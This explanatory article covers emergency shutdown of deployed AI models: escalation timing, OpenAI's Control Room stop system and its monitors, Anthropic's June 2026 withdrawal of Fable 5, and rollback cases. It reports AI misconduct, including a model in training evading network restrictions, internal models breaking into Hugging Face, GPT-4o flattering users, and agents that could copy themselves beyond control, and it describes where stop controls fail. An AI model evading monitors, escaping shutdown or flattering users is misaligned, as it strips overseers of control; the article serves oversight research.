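# Emergency shutdown of deployed AI models and the time it takes to escalate incidents between companies

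## What it means to switch off a deployed model

An emergency shutdown takes a deployed AI model away from its users at short notice. The reason may be that strangers are using the model to break into computers, that the model is taking actions outside the limits its developer set, or that a government has ordered the shutdown. "Deployed" means in use by customers or the public. Developers also run models that only their own research and testing staff use, and several of the best-documented accidents so far involved those. The subject is partly technical, covering which switches exist and how fast they work. It also concerns people and companies, because whoever first notices the trouble may be unable to shut the model down and have to alert someone who can. Incident responders call this escalation.

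A 2026 case shows most of what switching off a deployed model involves. On 12 June, the American company Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had ordered it to shut out all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because Anthropic disputed that the model was dangerous, the case is much better evidence of how many companies stand between a model and its users than of how anyone spots a harmful model.

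### How a model reaches its users

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. The file does nothing until servers with specialised chips load it and run it to produce output, a process called inference. A popular model runs as many identical copies in several data centres at once. Other companies' software sends requests to the servers through the developer's interface for programs (its API), and the developer's own chat app uses the same servers.

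Cloud companies resell access too. When Fable 5 came out, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered it both through Amazon Bedrock, its own service for running models, and through a Claude platform that Anthropic operates and AWS only bills for. Other firms then build products on the model, such as coding assistants and note-taking software. The last link in this chain may be an agent, a model connected to tools and credentials that it uses to take actions over many steps. An agent might hold a password to a mailbox or a key to a payment system.

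Each party can cut off the access it controls. The developer can stop answering requests, a reseller can shut off access through its own service, and a software firm can remove the model from its product. A business that gave an agent credentials, for example to a mailbox, can revoke them. The model keeps running, but the agent can no longer use the mailbox.

The shutdown on 12 June reached the companies in this chain at different times. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Its status page showed the suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) from IsDown, a service that collects such pages. AWS then posted that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the wording, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026)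 gives the time as 9:26 p.m. Anthropic had to ask because AWS controlled access on that route. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. Notion, which makes note-taking software, announced at 11:04 p.m. that it had disabled the model and that customers' custom agents would use the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Netlify, whose gateway passes requests from other firms' software to models, did not report failing Fable requests until 4:25 the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

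These are the times when companies posted notices, which can be hours after access was actually cut off. Netlify's notice almost certainly came after the cutoff, because someone upstream had already acted and its requests were failing.

### Why a downloaded model has no switch

All of this depends on the weights staying on machines that the developer or a cloud partner controls, in which case the model is called hosted. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware without an account or a gateway. The developer can take down the download page, and a cloud company can shut off copies running on its own machines, but neither step affects copies that people run on their own hardware.

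*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for responding to dangerous models after release, sets open models aside for this reason and calls restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". It also describes a hypothetical case in which one company's model weights leak and nobody can switch the leaked model off. People use it to invent attacks on the filters of a second company's hosted model. The second company cannot patch its filters fast enough and has to withdraw its own product.

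Problems with open models are also harder to detect. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research institute RAND, points out that people can use and modify these models with little oversight, so the first sign of trouble may be the damage itself. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In principle, this hardware control could shut down a downloaded copy. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and countries would have to agree to put it in every advanced chip.

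### From one refused request to a dark data centre

For hosted models, switching off covers a wide range of actions, and most of them leave nearly all users undisturbed.

The smallest kind of stop blocks a single request. For example, a user who asks for code to break into a server gets a refusal but can still get an answer to a question about a spreadsheet. In Fable 5, a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs) does the blocking. AWS tells its customers that this can happen before the model starts to answer or partway through the output. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass technique behind the dispute and claims that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

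A developer can also cut off a single customer's account, either for misuse or for commercial reasons. In one non-urgent commercial case, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced the end of a coding company's contract, on the latest date the contract allowed. An operator can shut down part of an account instead. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, the whole company account. The product also blocks the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

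A developer can also remove one tool or feature for all users. An office assistant, for example, could keep drafting emails but lose the ability to send them. O'Brien and colleagues list many variants, including blocking web browsing, reducing the model's memory of earlier text, and capping requests per hour. In one of their scenarios, agents built on a company's model run a destabilisation campaign. The company then reinstates an hourly cap but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services.

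Rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one while the service keeps running. Companies can also roll back the code around a model. In July 2025 OpenAI rolled back a faulty code change that had disrupted some of its inference servers, affecting one model's API for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. Rolling back a model works only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so it would not fix a weakness that several generations share.

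Withdrawal removes a model for all its users, like a product recall. Fable 5 is the major example. Before that, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss both earlier cases, noted that neither model had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw one that businesses did depend on. Fable 5 shows that a short time on the market no longer makes a recall easy. It had also been out for three days, but GitHub, Notion and Netlify had already integrated it, and Anthropic was describing a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

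The largest stop ends all inference for every model a developer serves. The nearest public example was an accident. On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service overwhelmed the software that manages OpenAI's server clusters. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reported that ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora were down or degraded from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI identified the cause within minutes but needed hours to recover. A deliberate stop on this scale would affect customers with no fallback in the same way. That is a good reason to have smaller stops ready, since a developer whose only option is to stop everything will hesitate longer before using it.

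None of these stops reverses what has already happened. In an example from Gulf News, stopping an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system may not cancel the payment. Blocking further edits to customer records will not correct the earlier ones. Gulf News also cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that killing an agent's process may not be enough, so emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the link between agents and the servers running their models.

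### The time to stop

The useful measure of an emergency stop runs from the start of the harmful behaviour to its confirmed end. Six stages make it up:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{execute}} + t_{\text{clear up}}$$

1. Detect: from the first harmful act until somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Attribute: until they know which developer's model is responsible.
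3. Reach: until the news gets to a person with the authority and the means to act.
4. Decide: until that person gives the order.
5. Execute: until the model's output, or its access to other systems, has actually ended.
6. Clear up: until someone has confirmed that no copy, queued job or earlier instruction is still doing harm.

The stages can overlap, so the total time can be shorter than their sum. For example, a victim can start repairing records while the developer is still deciding, and a cautious business can disconnect an agent before learning whose model it runs on.

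When the developer itself notices the fault, it can skip attribution because it knows whose model it is, and it can reach the right person by paging a colleague. It still has to detect the fault, decide what to do, execute that decision and clear up afterwards. A classifier that blocks a single request combines detection, decision and execution in one automatic step. An outsider has none of these shortcuts. A hospital or a small software firm that finds an intruder in its systems may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, let alone whose agent it is.

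Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a firm needs 24 hours to notice an intrusion, 36 to trace it to a developer and 10 to find someone there who will listen. The developer then takes half an hour to decide, an hour to cut access and five hours to clear up, which brings the total to 76.5 hours. If the developer could cut access in 35 seconds, the maximum OpenAI states for Control Room, its stop system for research jobs, the total would fall by just under an hour, or about 1.3%. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop instruction arrives.

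Detecting a problem and deciding to act offer more room to save time than the shutdown itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test, running with reduced safeguards and not in public service, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reports that, according to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before that breach. If OpenAI's retrospective claim is right, better detection would have saved more time than any improvement to the switch. OpenAI has also set a time limit for decisions in its research and testing. Staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default when in doubt matters more than the exact time limit.

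The June withdrawal roughly fits the same pattern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government first telephoned at 1 p.m. and demanded that the models be taken down within 90 minutes. The formal order came more than four hours later, and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. About half of those nine hours passed before there was a binding order. The other half doesn't measure how quickly the models can be switched off, because it also includes the time Anthropic spent working out how to comply.

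### What is true in the claim that there is no off-switch

Companies can shut down the models they host. Anthropic withdrew one within hours. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its public serving systems, which are more centralised than its research systems, already have the means to take models down, though the 35-second figure does not apply to these public systems. These examples contradict Axios, which writes that there is "no actual red button that can shut off AI", and *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which argued that engineers have no easy way to shut down a model that people are misusing or that has gone rogue.

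A developer can switch off a deployed model without cutting the power, by stopping its servers from answering. The usual argument that AI cannot be switched off is that it runs across many data centres with backup systems, so there is no single plug to pull (The Indian Express, 2026). This argument has more force for a system that resists shutdown. If an agent had copied itself to machines outside the developer's control, the developer could not switch off those copies, just as it cannot switch off a model that others have downloaded. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

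There is no common shutdown mechanism that developers have tested, that somebody independent has verified, and that works in a known time. CIOL observes that OpenAI has published no independent test results even for Control Room. There is also no agreed trigger. RAND finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and Anthropic concedes that the industry has no consensus on how to grade a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which leaves governments without a standard for when to act. The industry also lacks a shared emergency contact. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, but that helps only an outsider who already knows that the model is Anthropic's.

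## Which stop controls exist and how fast they have worked

In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. Most of the delay came after the alert, in deciding to stop the run and stopping it. The model had no customers yet, so this was not the shutdown of a deployed model.

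NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failed automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff had apparently expected the system to stop the run. When it didn't, they could not tell whether it had broken or had classified the run as harmless.

OpenAI already had a rule that staff should pause any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes. It described the rule to 31 members of Congress on 2 September, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). The rule depends on staff being ready to apply it when a machine has let a job continue. In the chatbot incident later that month, the run should have ended about half an hour after the alert, but it went on for roughly five times as long.

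### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November OpenAI announced a system that takes part of this problem out of people's hands. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every job in the company's research that draws on a model, and that can halt the model's output for any one of them. It involves three pieces of software. The workload is the researcher's program, for example a training experiment or a test of a model's abilities. The inference engine is the model itself, running on its chips. The Control Room service sits beside both and keeps the list of which jobs may continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

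1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, which records it and returns an identifier. OpenAI requires any job that involves an agent to have an approved safety case, meaning a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request to an inference engine and attaches the identifier.
3. The engine passes the identifier to Control Room and asks whether the job may still run.
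4. If the answer is yes, the engine generates the output and returns it to the job.
5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's code may keep sending requests, but the engine now refuses them.

This sequence works without telling the agent to stop or relying on its cooperation. An agent runs in a loop in which the model produces text, the surrounding program carries out the action the text calls for, and the result goes back to the model, which then produces more text. The loop cannot continue if the model produces no more text.

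Revoking the identifier also stops a job on every engine without interrupting other jobs. Diario TI explains that one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs at once. Switching off an engine would therefore interrupt other people's work and could miss part of the job.

OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the engines rather than in the research programs because many separate teams constantly write and change those programs, while all of them get model output through a few shared routes. A bug in an experiment can break a stop command in that experiment's own code, but it cannot easily break a check in the engine. The mechanism works only if every engine performs the check, so OpenAI continuously sweeps for models started outside the system.

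### Where the 35 seconds come from

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent answers to avoid repeating the same query. The research systems handle so many requests that querying Control Room for each one would be a heavy load.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a job makes 50 requests a second and the engine reuses each permission for 30 seconds. The engine then checks for permission once instead of 1,500 times. The drawback is that after somebody orders a stop, the engine may keep using its current permission until it expires. If Control Room's cache works in this ordinary way, the delay depends on how much time the permission has left, from almost none just before it expires to the longest wait just after a renewal. The published 35 seconds is a maximum, so the typical delay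 should be shorter.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the figure to zero. One general way to do this is to send each stop order directly to every engine instead of waiting for old permissions to expire. However, an engine that doesn't receive the order will keep running. Waiting for permissions to expire is slower, but it doesn't depend on a message arriving.

If Control Room had existed in September and the reviewer had ordered a stop as soon as they opened the case, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the first misbehaviour. The two-and-a-half-hour delay came from the lack of a stop order.

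### What happens when the switch itself breaks

Control Room fails closed, meaning that the engines refuse all requests while the service is down, so an attacker gains nothing by knocking it out. Raj describes this as how the system works in general. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian-language news site The Insider, reports that at the time of the announcement the rule already covered research on frontier models (the most capable ones), and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

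When a system fails closed, any fault in the permission service cuts off everyone who relies on it. In a research department, this means lost experiments. On a public service, it would mean an outage for hospitals and software firms as well as casual users. The monitoring service that caused OpenAI's December 2024 outage had a similar effect.

Internal and public machines are also not always cleanly separated. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), its write-up of the small rollback that July, explains that the faulty change went to a cluster that mainly handled low-priority work. The cluster also managed some inference for paying customers, who lost service as a result. A developer that wants a strict switch for one group of jobs first has to know which other jobs share the machinery.

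### What Control Room does not reach

Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models that other companies rent from OpenAI. Separate systems take those down, and OpenAI does not say how long they take. A takedown of the public service should be simpler to order because the service is more centralised, but that does not establish how long the takedown would take.

Even within research, Control Room stops the model's output but leaves the surrounding program running. CIOL presents this as a strength because the stop does not need the program's cooperation. However, if an agent has already started a script that copies files, the script can keep running without further output from the model. Control Room cuts the agent's link to the model, which is only one of the measures in the August advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. To stop the script, an operator has to block the network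 or revoke the credentials separately.

The clean-up therefore needs its own plan. An operator has to know which programs the agent started and which passwords and keys it held, and somebody has to check each of them after the output has stopped. Control Room shortens the execution stage described earlier, but only for model output. It does not do the clean-up, though it may reduce the work slightly by stopping the agent sooner.

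It is also hard to judge how Control Room performs in use. There are no independent tests, and CIOL points out that OpenAI has not said how often it has terminated a job this way or how many of those terminations followed false alarms. The number of false alarms matters because researchers who lose a week's training run to one will press for a higher threshold, which means later stops.

### Who or what gives the order

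A person who has to read through an agent's history cannot order a stop within seconds, so OpenAI lets monitoring software send the instruction. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published eleven days before the Control Room announcement, describes four automated layers. The first uses activation probes, small detectors that read signals inside the model as it works. A second model then reviews the behaviour, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, before people respond. Systems like this usually run the checks that need the least computation first, so that the more demanding ones have less to review.

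Monitoring still requires considerable computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of that used by the inference being monitored. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. In August, after concluding that its newer model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

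With Control Room in place, a monitor that detects a severe enough problem can send the stop order directly. This is close to the fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases that OpenAI had told Congress it was still building in early September. Diario TI notes that OpenAI does not explicitly present the new system as a repair for the September failure, although it cites the incident as an example of its monitor working. The monitor did work, but an automatic stop should have followed then too. OpenAI has not yet shown publicly that alerts now reliably trigger a stop under pressure.

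### Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence about stopping a public service comes from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after an order from the Department of Commerce. The order was issued under export-control law, which governs what technology may go to foreigners. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic said this included its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general public shutdown.

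Anthropic could not have blocked only foreign nationals by checking passports at sign-up, because many people reach a model through their company's internal software, and the developer sees only the company's account. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm that advised businesses on the order, warned that the rules could cover any internal tool, agent or automatic system that sends data to a controlled model. The rules could also extend to "deemed exports", where a foreign national uses the technology without any of it leaving the country. To comply by blocking only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to find out that evening the nationality of every employee using its customers' tools.

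Accounts of the sequence differ. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic first restricted foreign nationals, then suspended the models for everyone when it could not verify nationality. Anthropic's statement of 12 June describes a single step, the immediate removal of access for all customers. The single step is more likely because the statement was issued that day and the first notices from other companies also refer to all users.

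The other difference is when the clock started. Anthropic's statement mentions only the letter of 5:21 p.m., but the Anthropic source cited by Axios said the 90-minute demand was made in the earlier telephone call. That demand set a deadline of 2:30 p.m., and Anthropic's status page did not show the suspension until 6 hours and 20 minutes later, about three and a half hours after the letter. Measuring from the letter is fairer to Anthropic, because a telephone call is not a binding order. The delay after the 2:30 deadline matters more to anyone who believes the danger was real, since the model would have been just as dangerous then as at 5:21.

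Software developer Simon Willison lost access to Fable 5 abruptly. He recorded a last successful request, and then the server began returning a 404 error, the standard reply for something that does not exist. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, a secondary account, reports this. It also reports that Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many models, told customers it did not know "if or when" access would return. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a firm such as Notion could switch its customers to an older one the same night.

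The stop may not have been necessary. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. The company also reviewed a report that it believed had led to the order, and said the abilities demonstrated in it were widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a method that bypassed them broadly.

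Anthropic, an interested party, argued in part that no developer can currently make a model proof against every trick, so developers should make tricks narrow or difficult to carry out and shut down successful attacks as they occur. For that purpose it had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which lost it some goodwill. On this view, a developer should respond to a narrow bypass by cutting off the attacker and retraining the filter, because a recall would also take the model away from users who did nothing wrong. The argument is reasonable if the monitoring catches attacks quickly, but Anthropic's statement does not say how long detection takes.

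### Nineteen days to come back

The models returned in stages. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations with separate government approval, according to Mitchell. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates Fable 5's return to 1 July on Anthropic's own platforms, including its API and the coding tool Claude Code. Fable was offline there for 18 to 19 days, measured from the evening of 12 June. Counting from the order to the last reports of its return adds about a day.

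Anthropic brought Fable back with the new classifier and the plan for a round-the-clock reporting team described earlier. Outsiders can't tell from the classifier whether the government had found a real weakness that Anthropic then fixed, or whether Anthropic made moderate concessions to end what it had called a misunderstanding.

Shutting down Fable took hours, but restoring it took weeks. Customers with products built on it had no date to plan around, and the developer had no agreed list of conditions to meet. An official or executive who knows that restoration may take three weeks needs much stronger evidence before acting than one who can switch the model back on the next morning.

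OpenAI has had the same experience with models inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks behaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access. Before restoring a limited version, it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. In both cases the time went to repairs, which a faster switch would not have shortened.

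### Replacing a version and muting an account

Two cases from 2025 show public services dealing with bad behaviour by less drastic means.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, including when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI described its response in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post of 2 May 2025. The company watched user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

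The system prompt is a useful intermediate control because a developer can change it in one place without moving any weights. But changing it only reduces the bad behaviour, and OpenAI still had to replace the model. That took 24 hours partly because OpenAI chose to go slowly, which it said was to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. A developer facing a more serious danger could accept some instability and go faster, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much faster.

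Before release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the numerical tests and the trial with ordinary users looked good, and the company relied on those results. The delay in this case therefore began before the faulty version reached the public, when nobody had the authority, or perhaps the confidence, to treat the testers' concern as a reason to stop.

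On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and temporarily disabled the bot's replies. In an apology four days later, it blamed a change to code that fed the bot. The change had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. xAI stressed that the language model itself was not the cause. If that is right, rolling back the model would not have fixed the problem. Disabling the replies and removing the faulty code stopped the posts.

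The posts were public, so people outside xAI could see the problem as soon as the company could. Most harmful uses of a model take place in private conversations or as actions inside someone's computer system, where a problem could easily have lasted longer than 16 hours.

OpenAI's published timeline of an ordinary software fault offers a further comparison. On 2 October 2025, a mistaken change to permissions locked users in some workspaces out of features. OpenAI noticed after 41 minutes, made a first correction 1 hour and 43 minutes later, and needed another 4 hours and 8 minutes to finish. As part of the work, staff ran a script by hand to deal with cached permissions across all the affected clusters. The case differs from an emergency shutdown because no model misbehaved and the fix restored access, but it shows how long a correction can take to reach every part of a large public service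 after staff have understood the fault.

| Case | Trigger | Time to decide | Time to execute | Scope | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattering answers after an update | About two days from full release to the first correction | About 24 hours for the rollback | One model version in ChatGPT | The earlier version took over and service continued |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts on X | Within the 16 hours that the faulty code was live | Included in the 16 hours | Grok's replies on X | Replies returned after xAI removed the code |
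| OpenAI permissions fault, October 2025 | Users locked out of features | 41 minutes to notice; decision time not separate | 1 h 43 min to a first fix, 4 h 8 min more to finish | Affected workspaces | Complete about 6.5 hours after the start |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US export-control order | About 4 h 20 min from the reported call to the order | About 3.5 hours from the order to Anthropic's notice | Two models, all customers | Fable after 18 to 19 days; Mythos earlier for some US organisations |
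| OpenAI training run, September 2026 (internal) | Alert about contact with an outside chatbot | Most of 2.5 hours | Not separate from the decision | One training run | Training of the most capable models resumed on 1 October |

The times in this table are measured from different starting points, so ranking them by speed would be meaningless. The GPT-4o time is measured from the release of a faulty version, and the Fable time from a telephone call from the government. The table also includes only a small number of cases, and companies that publish accounts of their mistakes are overrepresented.

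All of the public cases took far longer than 35 seconds, and most took hours even after someone had decided to act, partly because the actions were larger. Control Room revokes one job, while Anthropic had to remove two models from every route to its customers. A fast stop for a deployed model might therefore have to start with the smallest action that could halt the harm, such as suspending one account or blocking one tool, followed by the slower withdrawal if that fails.

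### Guidelight's grades for containment plans

A company that decides in advance what it will cut off and who can order it should lose less time to the kind of confusion OpenAI had in September. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safety practices for advanced AI, looked at whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published such plans.

Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol, written in advance, that a developer activates on finding that a model is trying to get around human control. According to a summary by the business news site Inc. Russia, the plan should specify which access rights the developer revokes, who may keep working with the model and under what conditions, and when the system must go completely offline. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the news site TechCrunch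 that he was surprised by how little public information there was on this.

The graders used six priority practices from Guidelight's own standard and looked only at public material. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian account of TechCrunch's report, lists some of them: developers logging and monitoring what their models do internally, suspending work after a rise in flagged behaviour, bringing in independent checkers and publishing the results.

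OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. OpenAI earned its score mostly by suspending or interrupting its own work several times after safety incidents and describing what it would do before restarting, but Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents. Adler connected the higher score to the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI disclosed more about how it isolates a misbehaving model. A developer that has had no serious incident has no public record of stopping anything, so it may look less prepared on this measure than one that has had several.

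Anthropic's place at the bottom is compatible with its withdrawal of two models in a single evening two months earlier, in June. Anthropic withdrew them to obey an outside order, and the models were doing what their customers asked. Guidelight was interested in what the company would do on its own initiative if a model worked against it, and noted that Anthropic's August risk report did not mention restricting deployment.

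*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In this broader study, Anthropic was at the other end of the ranking, with the highest score, 34%. The Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk in general, so a company can do comparatively well on them and still have published little about emergencies. The study's main criticism, which applies to both exercises, is that the commitments are so vague that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

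In response to Guidelight's report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a process for restricting permissions, suspending workloads, limiting distribution or taking a model offline entirely, and has used it. Google said the report did not reflect all of its safety measures but did not answer when TechCrunch asked whether it had an undisclosed plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing risk assessment framework.

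A poor grade is weak evidence about a company's unpublished plans, as Assodigitale's account acknowledges. Developers also have reasons to keep a good plan private. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told TechCrunch that competition is one. Legal risk is another, because a company that breaks a very specific public promise may be sued for false advertising. A detailed list of what gets cut off first could also help someone avoid being cut off.

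Those reasons better explain why a company would withhold the details of a plan than why it wouldn't say whether it has one. Meta could have answered yes without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. A company could also publish who can order a stop, how long it allows for the decision and how often it rehearses, while keeping the technical steps secret. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* argues that nobody can currently test forecasts of human extinction, but anyone can check whether a developer has a containment plan. That is true of a published plan, but to learn whether an unpublished one works, someone independent would have to read it and watch the company carry it out.

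## Why no standard emergency switch has been adopted

People use "AI kill switch" to mean two things. A universal switch would stop any AI system anywhere. A developer standard would be a common set of rules under which each developer could stop its own hosted models within a known time, with named people in charge and outsiders checking that it works. Neither exists, but most published objections apply only to the universal switch.

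*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites refineries and chemical plants as places where emergency shutdown systems are standard equipment. Each plant has its own system, and nobody proposes a single switch for all the world's refineries. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, makes the same distinction for AI, calling a worldwide stop "an almost impossible thing to do" and a local cutoff "technically trivial".

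An earlier RAND report by Vermeer examined how AI might be stopped worldwide after a catastrophic loss of control. One option was to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere. This might not work because some equipment is better shielded than the rest, and it would damage critical infrastructure and risk nuclear escalation. Another option, shutting down the internet, would face formidable technical and logistical barriers.

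A developer standard does not require anything so drastic. O'Brien and colleagues called for an industry-wide approach in 2023 and listed reasons companies might fail to act. In *From Crisis to Control*, Neilon (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Guidelight's grades suggest the public record had improved little by August 2026.

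### Copies on many hosts

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objects that AI runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and you would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is a good argument against a universal switch, but a developer only has to find the copies of its own model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large deployments run on clusters owned by cloud companies. These companies know who rents their chips and can cut off a customer directly.

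The Fable 5 withdrawal showed that a stop request can pass through a chain of hosts in one evening. It also showed that a more selective control was missing, since an order about foreign nationals led to what Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls a de facto global shutdown.

A shutdown is harder to coordinate when a model has many hosts. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that chips, data centres, networks and software each have their own possible switches, and that the developer may not control them. Someone has to work out where the incident comes from, the least disruptive way to end it, who can take that action and how to contact them. A developer can settle much of this in advance. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a shared playbook for developers, cloud companies and regulators, setting out what each can see, what each can switch off and when each must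 inform the others.

Open-weight models are harder to shut down, because no rule about a developer's own servers can recall copies held elsewhere. But a hospital that depends on a hosted model benefits from a reliable way to shut that model down, even if other models lack one.

O'Brien and colleagues also raise the indirect problem that a company may see no point in withdrawing a hosted model if an open one will soon match it. That is a reasonable argument against keeping a model off the market for years, but it is much weaker in an emergency, when the aim is to end harm the model is doing now. It has some force when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, as Anthropic claimed they could in the Fable case, because a shutdown then prevents less harm.

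### Actions already under way

Stopping a model's output does not recall what it has already sent. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who obtains a pathogen design from a model and circulates it. Disabling the account does not stop that design from spreading, although tighter access may prevent the next one. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can make an incident seem over while connected services are still processing an agent's earlier instructions.

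These are good reasons to limit in advance what agents can do. An agent that checks invoices, for example, does not need permission to pay them. The same reasons support defining "stopped" in a standard so that it includes the clear-up.

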